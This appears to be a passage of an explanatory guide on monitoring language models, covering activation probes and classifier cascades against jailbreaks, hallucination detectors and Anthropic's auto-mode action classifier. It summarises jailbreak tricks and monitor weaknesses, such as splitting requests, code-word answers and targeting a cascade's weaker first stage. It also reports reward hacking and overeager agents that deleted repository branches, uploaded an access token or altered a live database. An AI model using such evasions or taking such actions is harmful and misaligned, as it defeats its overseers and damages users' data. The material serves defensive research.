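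In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured the accuracy of probes trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They tested the probes on new prompts, including some written by outside red-teamers. The best low-compute probe fell between two dedicated classifiers in accuracy, which used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. Retraining a copy of the model's final layer worked better, about as well as a classifier using 25% as much compute as the model, and added only one layer's worth of computation.

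The red-teamers in that study attacked different models, guarded by different detectors, and didn't know about the probes, so the results can't show how well a probe holds up against someone trying to fool it. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the final output. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also says that probes can often be harder to bypass than text filters, but it recommends using both and stresses that probes need calibration and validation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raise the possibility that a probe is less robust under direct attack, partly because it is built into the model the attacker is manipulating. Settling the question would require testing attacks aimed at a probe.

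Developers can also make the activations easier to read by appending a question such as "Does this message ask for harmful biological information?" They then read the activations at the question's last token, where the activations contain the information the model uses to answer. This takes more computation than reading the conversation alone. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes how to do this without affecting the chatbot's conversation. The system adds the question to a temporary branch of the stored conversation, reads the activations once and then discards the branch. The paper investigates whether such a question helps because of the criterion it names or because it asks for a classification.

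### Scoring an answer before it is finished

A linear probe scores every token in the same pass that generates it, whereas a separate classifier needs at least one more pass. Activations may also reveal a problem before the text does. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that activations often revealed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, while the visible text still looked harmless or ambiguous. The paper recommends such probes as an early warning alongside checks of the finished output.

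Training a probe to do this raises a problem that Anthropic's first output classifier also had. Every token is labeled according to the whole exchange, but the monitor has to score text mid-sentence. Suppose two of the pharmacy's training examples both begin "The leaflet for these tablets has a section on dose". One goes on to tell the customer to take two and is labeled 1, for a violation. The other quotes the leaflet and is labeled 0. The probe then does best in training by giving the shared opening a score of 0.5, although there is nothing wrong with it. In use, that score could stop a good answer after its first few words.

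*Constitutional Classifiers++* changes the training in two ways. The first is to average the logits over a sliding window of the last M tokens, with M set to 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

Averaging the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens keeps one odd token from triggering a flag. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of +6, the average is about −3.4, which is still clearly acceptable. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If the logits jump from −4 to +4 when the forbidden content begins, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero.

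The second change is to the loss. The positions in an exchange no longer count equally. Each one gets a weight that grows with its own averaged logit:

loss = sum over t of w_t × (cross-entropy of label and σ(z̄_t))

w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / (sum over all positions s of e^(z̄_s/τ))

The constant τ controls how uneven the weights are. A very small τ puts almost all the weight on the position with the highest logit, and a very large τ weights all positions about equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

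For example, an exchange might have only three positions, two in the opening with averaged logits of −4 and one in the ending with an averaged logit of +3.

| Label of the exchange | Loss if all positions count equally | Loss with the weights above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violation | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Acceptable | 1.03 | 3.04 |

In the violation, the probe scores the opening as harmless and the ending as harmful, which is what the developers want. Equal weights penalize it heavily for the opening. With the new weights, the opening's two positions together get less than 0.2% of the weight, so scoring them as harmless adds almost no penalty. In the acceptable exchange, the high logit at the end is a false alarm, and the new weights increase the penalty because nearly all the weight falls on that mistake. This is appropriate for a monitor that stops an answer mid-stream, since a single false flag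 prevents the customer from receiving the rest of the answer.

The researchers tested these changes on a probe that read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers who had not contributed to the training data tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse, as did probes that read only some of the layers. The researchers set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that threshold, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all the layers. It did better than an extra-small external classifier and nearly as well as a small one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific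 requests than the classifiers did, a difference that refusal rates on general conversations would not show.

In deployment, the researchers replaced the sliding window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average. The monitor therefore stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits.

### A few harmful words in a very long prompt

Averaging over 16 tokens removes noise, but averaging over a whole text can also remove the signal. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt is ordinary code except for a 30-token request for an attack tool. If the probe gives the request's tokens a logit of +6 and all the others −3, the average for the whole prompt is −2.9997, almost the same as the −3 it would be without the request.

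In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe running into this problem at Google DeepMind when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They monitored only the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not the answers, and didn't test whether a probe could interrupt an answer partway through. They trained mainly on short prompts and tested on long ones, some close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. Training on long prompts as well would have cost 22 times as much.

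Their remedy, MultiMax, takes the highest value in the text instead of the average:

score = sum over h of max over j of (v_h · y_j)

A small neural network first transforms the activations of each token j into a new list, y_j. Each v_h is a set of learned weights, and the dot stands for a weighted sum like a linear probe's. For each v_h, only the token with the highest value counts. In the example above, a request with a logit of +6 would keep its full value however much code surrounded it.

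Taking the maximum creates a new problem, because any one of a million harmless tokens could score high by accident. As a compromise, the researchers averaged scores within windows of 10 tokens and took the highest average. Within each window, the probe gives more weight to tokens it has learned are informative, as an attention probe does across the whole text.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
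| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Highest 10-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a model judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe had a miss rate of about 14% on short prompts but missed almost everything on long ones, so a developer who tested it only on short prompts would not have found the problem. MultiMax wrongly flagged one in 13 long harmless prompts, and a version with more sets of weights flagged 82% of them. The probe that takes the highest 10-token average did not fail this badly on long texts. Kramár and colleagues chose it for further tests because it did statistically significantly better than the baseline designs, including the linear and attention probes. A variant of it made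 slightly fewer errors on the test data, but its error bars were far larger. The chosen probe still missed 26% of attacks that unfold over several messages.

Chance also affects such comparisons. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, a separate set of examples used for such choices. They also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, try about 2,500 designs. Its search independently produced a design that takes the maximum. The best few designs were statistically indistinguishable from each other, but they clearly beat the linear probes. Choosing a better design reduced errors far more than choosing a lucky starting point.

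None of the designs solved the problem of attackers who adapt, and Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. For the last column of the table, a language model rewrote each forbidden request as a natural part of a story. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the monitor let it through and Gemini then gave a harmful answer, which excluded rewrites that merely made the request innocent. The chosen probe missed more than twice as many of these disguised attacks as the model judge did. This is evidence against assuming that a probe is hard to fool because it reads activations, at least for cyberattack requests and single-layer probes.

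Their findings nonetheless informed the probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. A probe used there doesn't have to be the only detector.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger detector

A cascade with two thresholds lets the probe settle the clear cases and sends the rest to a language model. If p is the probe's score, the verdict is

- pass, if p ≤ τ₁
- the language model's verdict, if τ₁ < p < τ₂
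- flag, if p ≥ τ₂

If τ₁ is 0.2 and τ₂ is 0.9, for example, the system would pass a prompt scored 0.1, flag one scored 0.95 and send one scored 0.5 to the language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the language model and raises the cost.

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of their chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at roughly 2% of the cost. Their error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The exact size of the saving is also uncertain. The paper describes its most accurate cascade as sending 8% of prompts to the language model, but an appendix gives about 3%. If those prompts were of average length, they alone would cost 8% or 3% as much as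 checking every prompt with the language model. The 2% figure must therefore refer to a cheaper setting or depend on the language model receiving shorter prompts.

The general arithmetic is simple. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost of a cascade as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. They ignore harmful traffic because there is so little of it. An early Anthropic cascade used a first-stage classifier that cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the total is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or about 77%, of the total, although it is the cheaper of the two, because it has to check everything.

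Escalating less traffic would save little more compute. Even with no escalation, the total would fall only from 0.433 to 0.333 units. Replacing the first stage with a probe removes nearly all of the 0.333. If the probe then escalates 5.5% of traffic, the total is about 0.055 units, an eighth of the original. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a similar saving.

The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it escalates exchanges rather than refusing them. Its misses are more serious because, in the simplest cascade, whatever it passes never reaches the second stage. If the first stage escalates 95% of violations and the second catches 90% of those, the whole system catches 85.5%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may exploit this by concentrating on the first stage, since they then need to fool only the weaker detector.

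They also found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its stronger detector alone, even though the weaker one could only clear cases before the stronger one saw them. They attribute this to the two detectors making different mistakes. Suppose the large classifier would wrongly flag 100 harmless exchanges, and the probe, with its threshold set low, clears 70 of them first. If the probe also clears 1% of the violations the classifier would have caught, the cascade raises 70% fewer false alarms than the classifier alone and catches 1% fewer violations. If both detectors made the same mistakes, the probe would escalate all 100 harmless exchanges and the cascade would be no more accurate than the classifier.

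The same reasoning supports ensembles, which combine the scores of several detectors into one. Suppose the logits of two detectors contain random errors of equal variance s², and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

s² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging reduces the variance by only 5% if ρ is 0.9, but by 40% if ρ is 0.2. A second detector is therefore more useful if it fails on different cases from the first, even if it is no more accurate.

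On Anthropic's 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the rankings from the probe and the small external classifier were less closely correlated than those from the two external classifiers, even though all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with the small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of any pair, while averaging the two external classifiers gave only a modest improvement. The researchers chose each pair's mixing weight on the same data they used to report its success, which somewhat inflates the results, but equal weights were nearly as good for the pairs that included the probe.

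### Constitutional Classifiers++ as a complete system

Anthropic built its second system because red-teamers had found two weaknesses in the first, which read inputs and outputs separately. Some attackers split a forbidden request into parts that looked harmless and had the model put them together. Others had the model disguise its answer with code words, so that only someone who had read the question could tell what the answer was about. Such tricks often make the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The difference between 32% and 49% worried the researchers, since an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

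The remedy was to read each answer together with its question. An "exchange classifier" first checks the prompt and then rechecks the whole exchange as the answer grows. It made successful attacks rarer but used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to read the output. The researchers then put an exchange classifier that needs less compute in front of it, creating the cascade with the 77% first stage. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model accounted for a threefold reduction by itself.

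The final system replaces the cheaper classifier with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score exceeds a threshold, an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 2.0 and the classifier's is −3.0, the combined logit is −0.25, which gives a score of 0.44. If the probe's logit is 4.0 instead, the combined logit is 0.85, which gives a score of 0.70. The probe therefore still affects the score after the classifier has run, and a high enough probe logit can outweigh a low classifier logit. In OpenAI's two-stage monitors, by contrast, the first stage detects topics such as biology rather than signs of an attack.

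From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system in shadow deployment, recording its verdicts on real traffic without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, with bounties of up to $35,000. In the following comparison, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

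| System | Cost, with the first system as 100 | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Per thousand attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 |

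This design greatly reduces the computation needed for monitoring. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in refusal rate depends on the baseline. Anthropic's headline comparison is between the final system's 0.05% and the 0.38% from 2025, a drop of 87%. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for their chemical-weapons classifiers, about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. When Anthropic's researchers deployed their own version of the separate input and output classifiers, it refused 0.073%, and the final system improves on that by about a third. The final system also refuses more than two of its own predecessors, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* leads with the second of these, the two-stage cascade.

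Even the figures for these four systems are only loosely comparable. The first three come from the first week after each system was deployed, and the last comes from a month of shadow deployment. All four are flag rates. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused. If some of those refusals were correct, the false positive rate is lower than 0.05%. Neither source reports how many refusals were correct or how many violations in real traffic got through.

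The vulnerability counts favour the later systems, but rates based on one, two or five events have wide confidence intervals. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the first system to Claude Opus 4 for the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last. For the last two systems, the researchers also changed the bounty rules, replaced four of the eight questions and let participants see sample questions with the marking scheme. These changes should have made attackers more effective, which makes the final system's low count more impressive. However, its one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, while the single attack that worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100.

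No participant found an attack on the final system that obtained answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The bounty program had the same result for the two-stage cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. When a bounty program turns up no universal jailbreak, the result therefore reflects what its participants managed in the time they spent.

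### A probe belongs to one model

The pharmacy could use most of these ideas only with its chatbot supplier's help. If it rents a model over the internet and receives only text, it can build a cascade from a small classifier and a judge, but it cannot probe the model's activations. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it could train a probe on its pharmacists' labels and the synthetic examples it already has.

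The pharmacy would then have to keep the probe with the model it was trained on, because a probe's weights apply to the activations of one version, whereas a text classifier can read any chatbot's answers. Further training can change what a given combination of activations represents, while the probe goes on producing scores that look normal. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that researchers usually test a probe on the same model they developed it for, and examines whether probes for harmfulness, private information and other properties remain valid after routine updates. Before switching to a new version of the chatbot, the pharmacy would need to run its labelled exchanges through that version, measure the old probe's errors on the new activations, and retrain the probe if the errors had risen.

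## Detecting false or unsupported statements

The sentence "the limit is 8 tablets in 24 hours" may be true of one medicine and false of another, so a detector trained to recognise forbidden content cannot judge its truth from the wording. The detector needs to compare the sentence with something else, such as a document or the model's other answers to the same question, or check the reasoning behind the answer.

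Human fact-checkers mostly rely on documents. An ethnography of American fact-checking organisations, cited by Kekatos and colleagues, found that checkers look at whether a claim agrees with accepted sources instead of comparing it directly with the world. If a chatbot answers from documents, a monitor can check its answers against them in the same way.

### Comparing an answer with its documents

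In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and the model writes its answer from them. The monitor can read the same documents and run a grounding check, which splits the answer into claims, scores how well the documents support each one, and combines the scores into a verdict on the whole answer.

Suppose the pharmacy's system fetches an ibuprofen leaflet that sets a limit of 6 tablets in 24 hours and tells people on warfarin to ask a pharmacist first. The chatbot's reply contains three claims, and the detector gives each a support score between 0 and 1.

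| Claim | Support score | Relation to the leaflet | True? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The limit is 8 tablets in 24 hours | 0.03 | Contradicted | No |
| People on warfarin should ask a pharmacist first | 0.97 | Supported | Yes |
| Ibuprofen also comes as a gel | 0.08 | Not mentioned | Yes |

The average score is 0.36 and the lowest is 0.03, so either would probably trigger a flag. In a longer answer, an average can hide a single error, as it did when probes averaged over long prompts. If nine claims score 0.97 and the wrong limit scores 0.03, the average is 0.88. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem when labelling answers by giving each answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received. Judging an answer by its lowest-scoring claim causes more false alarms, as it does with probes. If a detector wrongly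 marks 3% of supported claims and these mistakes are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, of flawless answers with ten claims.

The claim about the gel is true, but the leaflet doesn't support it. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) describes a benchmark that labels unsupported additions like this one "baseless information" and contradictions "evident conflict". The pharmacy might block every conflict but let a pharmacist review the additions.

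A supported claim can also be false. If the manufacturer has lowered the limit to 4 tablets and the pharmacy still stores the old leaflet, "up to 6" will get a high support score. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) accepts this limitation deliberately, because anyone can then check a claim against the retrieved documents, which in many workplaces are the authoritative record. Its detector also links each suspicious fragment to the relevant passage. A pharmacist who sees "8 tablets" beside the leaflet's "6 tablets" can confirm the flag in seconds. With only a single score for the whole answer, she would have to search the leaflet for the problem.

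### How grounding checks perform on realistic documents

Chen and colleagues at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University compared five detectors on four datasets of questions answered from documents. In one dataset, researchers had instructed a language model to write wrong answers, and a model fine-tuned to find these artificial errors reached an F1 score of 0.996. In the other three, the errors arose naturally, and no detector reached 0.7. When Chen's team plotted the answers, the artificial errors also looked different from correct answers, while the natural errors were mixed in with them. Developers who test a grounding check only on artificial errors could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

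TRIVIA+, the researchers' own collection, had the longest documents, at up to 94,000 characters. The best detector on it was a model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt, which had a recall of 82% and a precision of 60%. About 35% of the answers contained an error, so these figures imply a false positive rate of about 29%. If the detector had the same recall and false positive rate on traffic where only 5% of answers contained an error, its precision would fall to about 13%.

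Real traffic may be easier than this, because Chen and colleagues selected questions for which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, to collect more errors. Their judge also dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. But detection was worse on long documents, which should concern anyone who works with them. The judge's F1 score fell from 0.71 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. ReDeEP, a detector that uses the model's internal attention patterns, could not process 14–22% of the answers because their documents were too long.

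People found the task hard too. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six labels per sentence. They also tried labels from a language model, which made some detectors look far better than they were. A judge given three worked examples scored 0.93 against the model's labels but 0.69 against the human ones, presumably because the two models made many of the same mistakes.

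Code is harder to check than prose. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) presents a detector that marks unsupported words in answers based on documents, code or the output of software tools. On its developers' own test, the detector scored 0.69 overall but 0.60 on answers from coding agents. Those answers often contain code that appears in no source, and some of the errors are misunderstandings of what the user wanted, which comparing the answer with the source files may not reveal.

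### Comparing repeated answers

Sometimes a search finds no document to check an answer against, for example when a customer asks a pharmacy's system how long an opened bottle of children's syrup keeps. The monitor can then run the same question through the model several times, because a made-up answer will often change from one run to the next. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a score based on this idea.

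First, the system samples ten answers with some randomness in the choice of words. It then groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each one implies the other. "Six months" and "half a year" belong in one group, and "three months" belongs in another. A language model or a smaller specialised model makes these comparisons. Finally, the system calculates the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

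Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose seven answers mean six months, two mean three months and one means one month:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the only share is 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded versions of "six months" would also score 2.30, although they all mean the same thing.

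This version needs only the text of the answers, so the pharmacy could use it with a rented model. The standard version also uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly. Both versions can group answers wrongly. When they asked when a television service had launched, some answers gave the exact date and others only the year. The year alone doesn't imply the exact date, so the system put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty about a correct answer.

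For a long answer, the system first splits the text into factual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions. The method requires a lot of computation for a monitor, since even a one-sentence answer needs ten extra generations before the customer sees anything.

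Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

A model can also be wrong in the same way every time. If it learned an outdated shelf life from its training data, it may answer "twelve months" in all ten samples. The entropy would be 0, as it would be if that answer were correct. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for errors that are arbitrary and change from one sample to the next, and they state that it does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad.

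*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats, compared with errors that vary. The researchers sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had answered wrongly, then separated the errors that stayed the same from those that varied. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones. It can do worse than chance because consistent errors have almost no entropy, while correct answers sometimes vary a little and so score higher.

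In tests of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, errors that varied across repeated answers to the same question became much rarer as the models got larger, but consistent errors did not. If newer models follow the same pattern, semantic entropy will detect a shrinking share of their mistakes.

A second model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined that probe's score with the score from a probe on the first model. This improved detection of consistent errors for all four models. The size of the second model also matters. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on one set of questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88,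 while a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised it only to 0.85.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

Other errors arise while the model is working something out. Suppose a customer has to take two tablets three times a day for two weeks, and asks how many packs of 16 to buy. The chatbot correctly works out that she needs 6 tablets a day, but then writes that 6 × 14 is 74 and tells her to buy five packs. She actually needs 84 tablets, or six packs. The leaflet may not contain any of these totals, but a monitor that reads the working can find the mistake in the second step.

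In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor by prompting an ordinary language model. The monitor runs alongside the answering model and receives each step as soon as it is complete, together with the question and all earlier steps. The prompt lists nine kinds of error, including omitted conditions, miscalculations and endless loops. It also instructs the monitor to ignore tentative remarks such as "maybe X is true", since a model may explore a wrong idea and then reject it. If the monitor finds an error, it names the type, quotes the faulty text and stops the answer.

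The monitor wrongly flagged two of 193 error-free chains of reasoning, a false positive rate of 1.04%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1% and 3.7%. A process reward model, which developers normally use to score steps of mathematical reasoning, wrongly flagged seven of the same chains. This difference is weak evidence that the new monitor is better.

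The other baseline had a much higher false positive rate, 84.46% (163 chains), but it used GPT-4o with a prompt for checking factual consistency, while the monitor with the 1.04% rate ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Wang and colleagues also tested their own prompt with GPT-4o, but only on flawed chains, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. Removing the list of error types from the monitor's prompt left the false positive rate at 1.04%. On 450 flawed chains, however, including the list raised the share in which Gemini 3 Flash identified the first wrong step from 63% to 87%.

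Omitted conditions were the hardest errors to locate. Even with the list, Gemini 3 Flash found the right step in only 42% of those chains. This would be a problem for the pharmacy, because an answer that doesn't account for the customer's age may contain no false step. The method also depends on formatting, because the monitor treats a blank line as the end of a step. When one model got stuck in a loop without blank lines, the monitor received the whole loop as a single step, and the response took 50 seconds instead of 42.

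### Declining to answer, compared with chance

When a monitor doubts an answer, the system can abstain, telling the user that it can't answer reliably. Abstaining reduces the number of wrong answers that users see, and blocking every answer would reduce it to zero. A useful test is therefore whether the monitor blocks more wrong answers than it would by blocking the same number of answers at random.

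*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) makes this comparison for agents that use simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The monitor follows fixed rules and takes about 7 microseconds per task. It abstains if the agent makes a second faulty tool call. It also abstains if the answer contains a number that appears in none of the tools' outputs, which is a very simple grounding check.

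On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor abstained 33.5% of the time, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. This looks like an improvement of 23 percentage points. But if b is the share of wrong answers without a monitor and a is the share of tasks on which the system abstains, random abstention would leave

b × (1 − a) = 0.558 × (1 − 0.335) ≈ 0.371

Abstaining at random would therefore have reduced wrong answers by almost 19 points, to 37.1%. Only about 4 of the 23 points came from the monitor's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. Those 4 points came from the rule about faulty tool calls. Of the abstentions it triggered, 85% were on tasks the agent would have got wrong. The rule about numbers had a precision of only 24%, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

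Precision gives a quick version of the same test, because random flags have a precision equal to the base rate of wrong answers. The monitor did no better than chance on three open-weight models, where its precision was 30% to 45% and 43% to 55% of the agents' answers were wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers fell by 24 points, an even larger drop than for GPT-4o-mini, but random abstention would have reduced them by about 31 points.

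Even the 4 points are doubtful, because they rest on a crude method of marking answers that looks for words from the task description. Gurram later re-marked the GPT-4o-mini answers using the values the tools should have returned. The monitor had abstained on 186 tasks, and the agent without a monitor had answered 100 of these wrongly. Abstaining on the same number of tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since two identical runs of the agent disagree on about 15% of labels. Gurram has withdrawn an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucination on every tool-calling model. The rule about numbers also cannot catch an agent that reports success without calling a tool, because there is then no output to compare with the answer.

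A detector can beat random abstention by picking up something trivial. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures of an answer's length often matched or outperformed more complex detectors, including semantic entropy. This was partly because many researchers had marked an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with a reference answer, a method that is sensitive to length. Several detectors did much worse when a language model marked the answers by meaning, which agreed better with human judgments. For one model and set of questions, the AUROC of a detector based on the probability the model assigned to its own words fell from 0.852 to 0.584, while that of semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729. The paper describes the first fall as 45.9%, but this is a percentage of the lower figure, and the fall is 31% of the starting value.

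Answer length takes almost no computation to measure. Before committing to ten extra generations per question, the pharmacy could score its labelled answers by length alone and check how many more errors semantic entropy finds when both methods flag the same share of answers.

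## Monitoring what AI agents do

Suppose the pharmacy chain gives its chatbot tools for placing and cancelling orders, which makes it an agent. A customer with two open orders writes "please cancel my order", and the agent cancels the wrong one, a repeat prescription for warfarin. The command it sends to the ordering software is correctly formed and routine, so a detector that looks for forbidden content would pass it.

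A bad answer usually does harm only when somebody acts on it, so the pharmacy may have time to correct it. A cancellation takes effect as soon as the software executes it, and some actions are irreversible, such as deleting files that have no backup. The right verdict also depends on what the customer authorised. If she had given the number of the warfarin order, the same command would have been correct, so the pharmacists can't label it without reading the conversation. Routine steps can also combine to produce an unacceptable result. For example, looking up an address, writing a file and sending an email might together send a customer's address to a stranger.

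### How auto mode checks a command

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default it asks permission first. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention. Users can instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes work to configure, or turn off the requests. In March 2026 Anthropic described a further option, auto mode, in which a monitor gives or refuses permission in the user's place.

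Anthropic's internal incident log records agents deleting branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and trying to alter a live database. In each case the agent was pursuing the user's goal but went further than the user intended, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. Anthropic tuned the monitor for this behaviour and for honest mistakes, such as an agent assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. The monitor should also block dangerous actions that have other causes, including prompt injection, in which hostile text in a file or web page hijacks the agent.

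Many actions never reach the classifier: file reads and searches, actions that match a user's own narrow permission rules, and edits to files inside the project, which are exempt because the user can review them in version history. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. These exemptions are safe only if they are narrow. Many users had given blanket permission to run Python, for example, and a Python script can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules when it starts, although Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

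The classifier is a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a long prompt. The prompt tells it to judge an action's real effect rather than its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge what the script does, and if the agent joins several commands together, they count as one action. The classifier then works through these steps:

1. It checks the action against more than 20 block rules. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.
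2. It looks for an exception. The agent may install software packages that the project already lists, for example, or upload changes to the branch it is working on.
3. It decides whether the user authorised the action. Whatever the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

Users can edit the rules, the exceptions and the list of systems the classifier trusts. By default, it trusts only the current repository. One of Anthropic's examples is much like the pharmacy's cancelled order. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block the deletion because the job might have belonged to someone else.

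The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. If it decides to block, it processes the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Only the final instruction changes, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the stored computation from the first.

Authorisation is harder to trace when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its task as if a user had written it, so every step of the task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while the original request is still visible. It runs the classifier again on the second agent's full action history before that agent returns its results, in case it was hijacked by something it read. At that point the classifier can only attach a warning to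 the results.

### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
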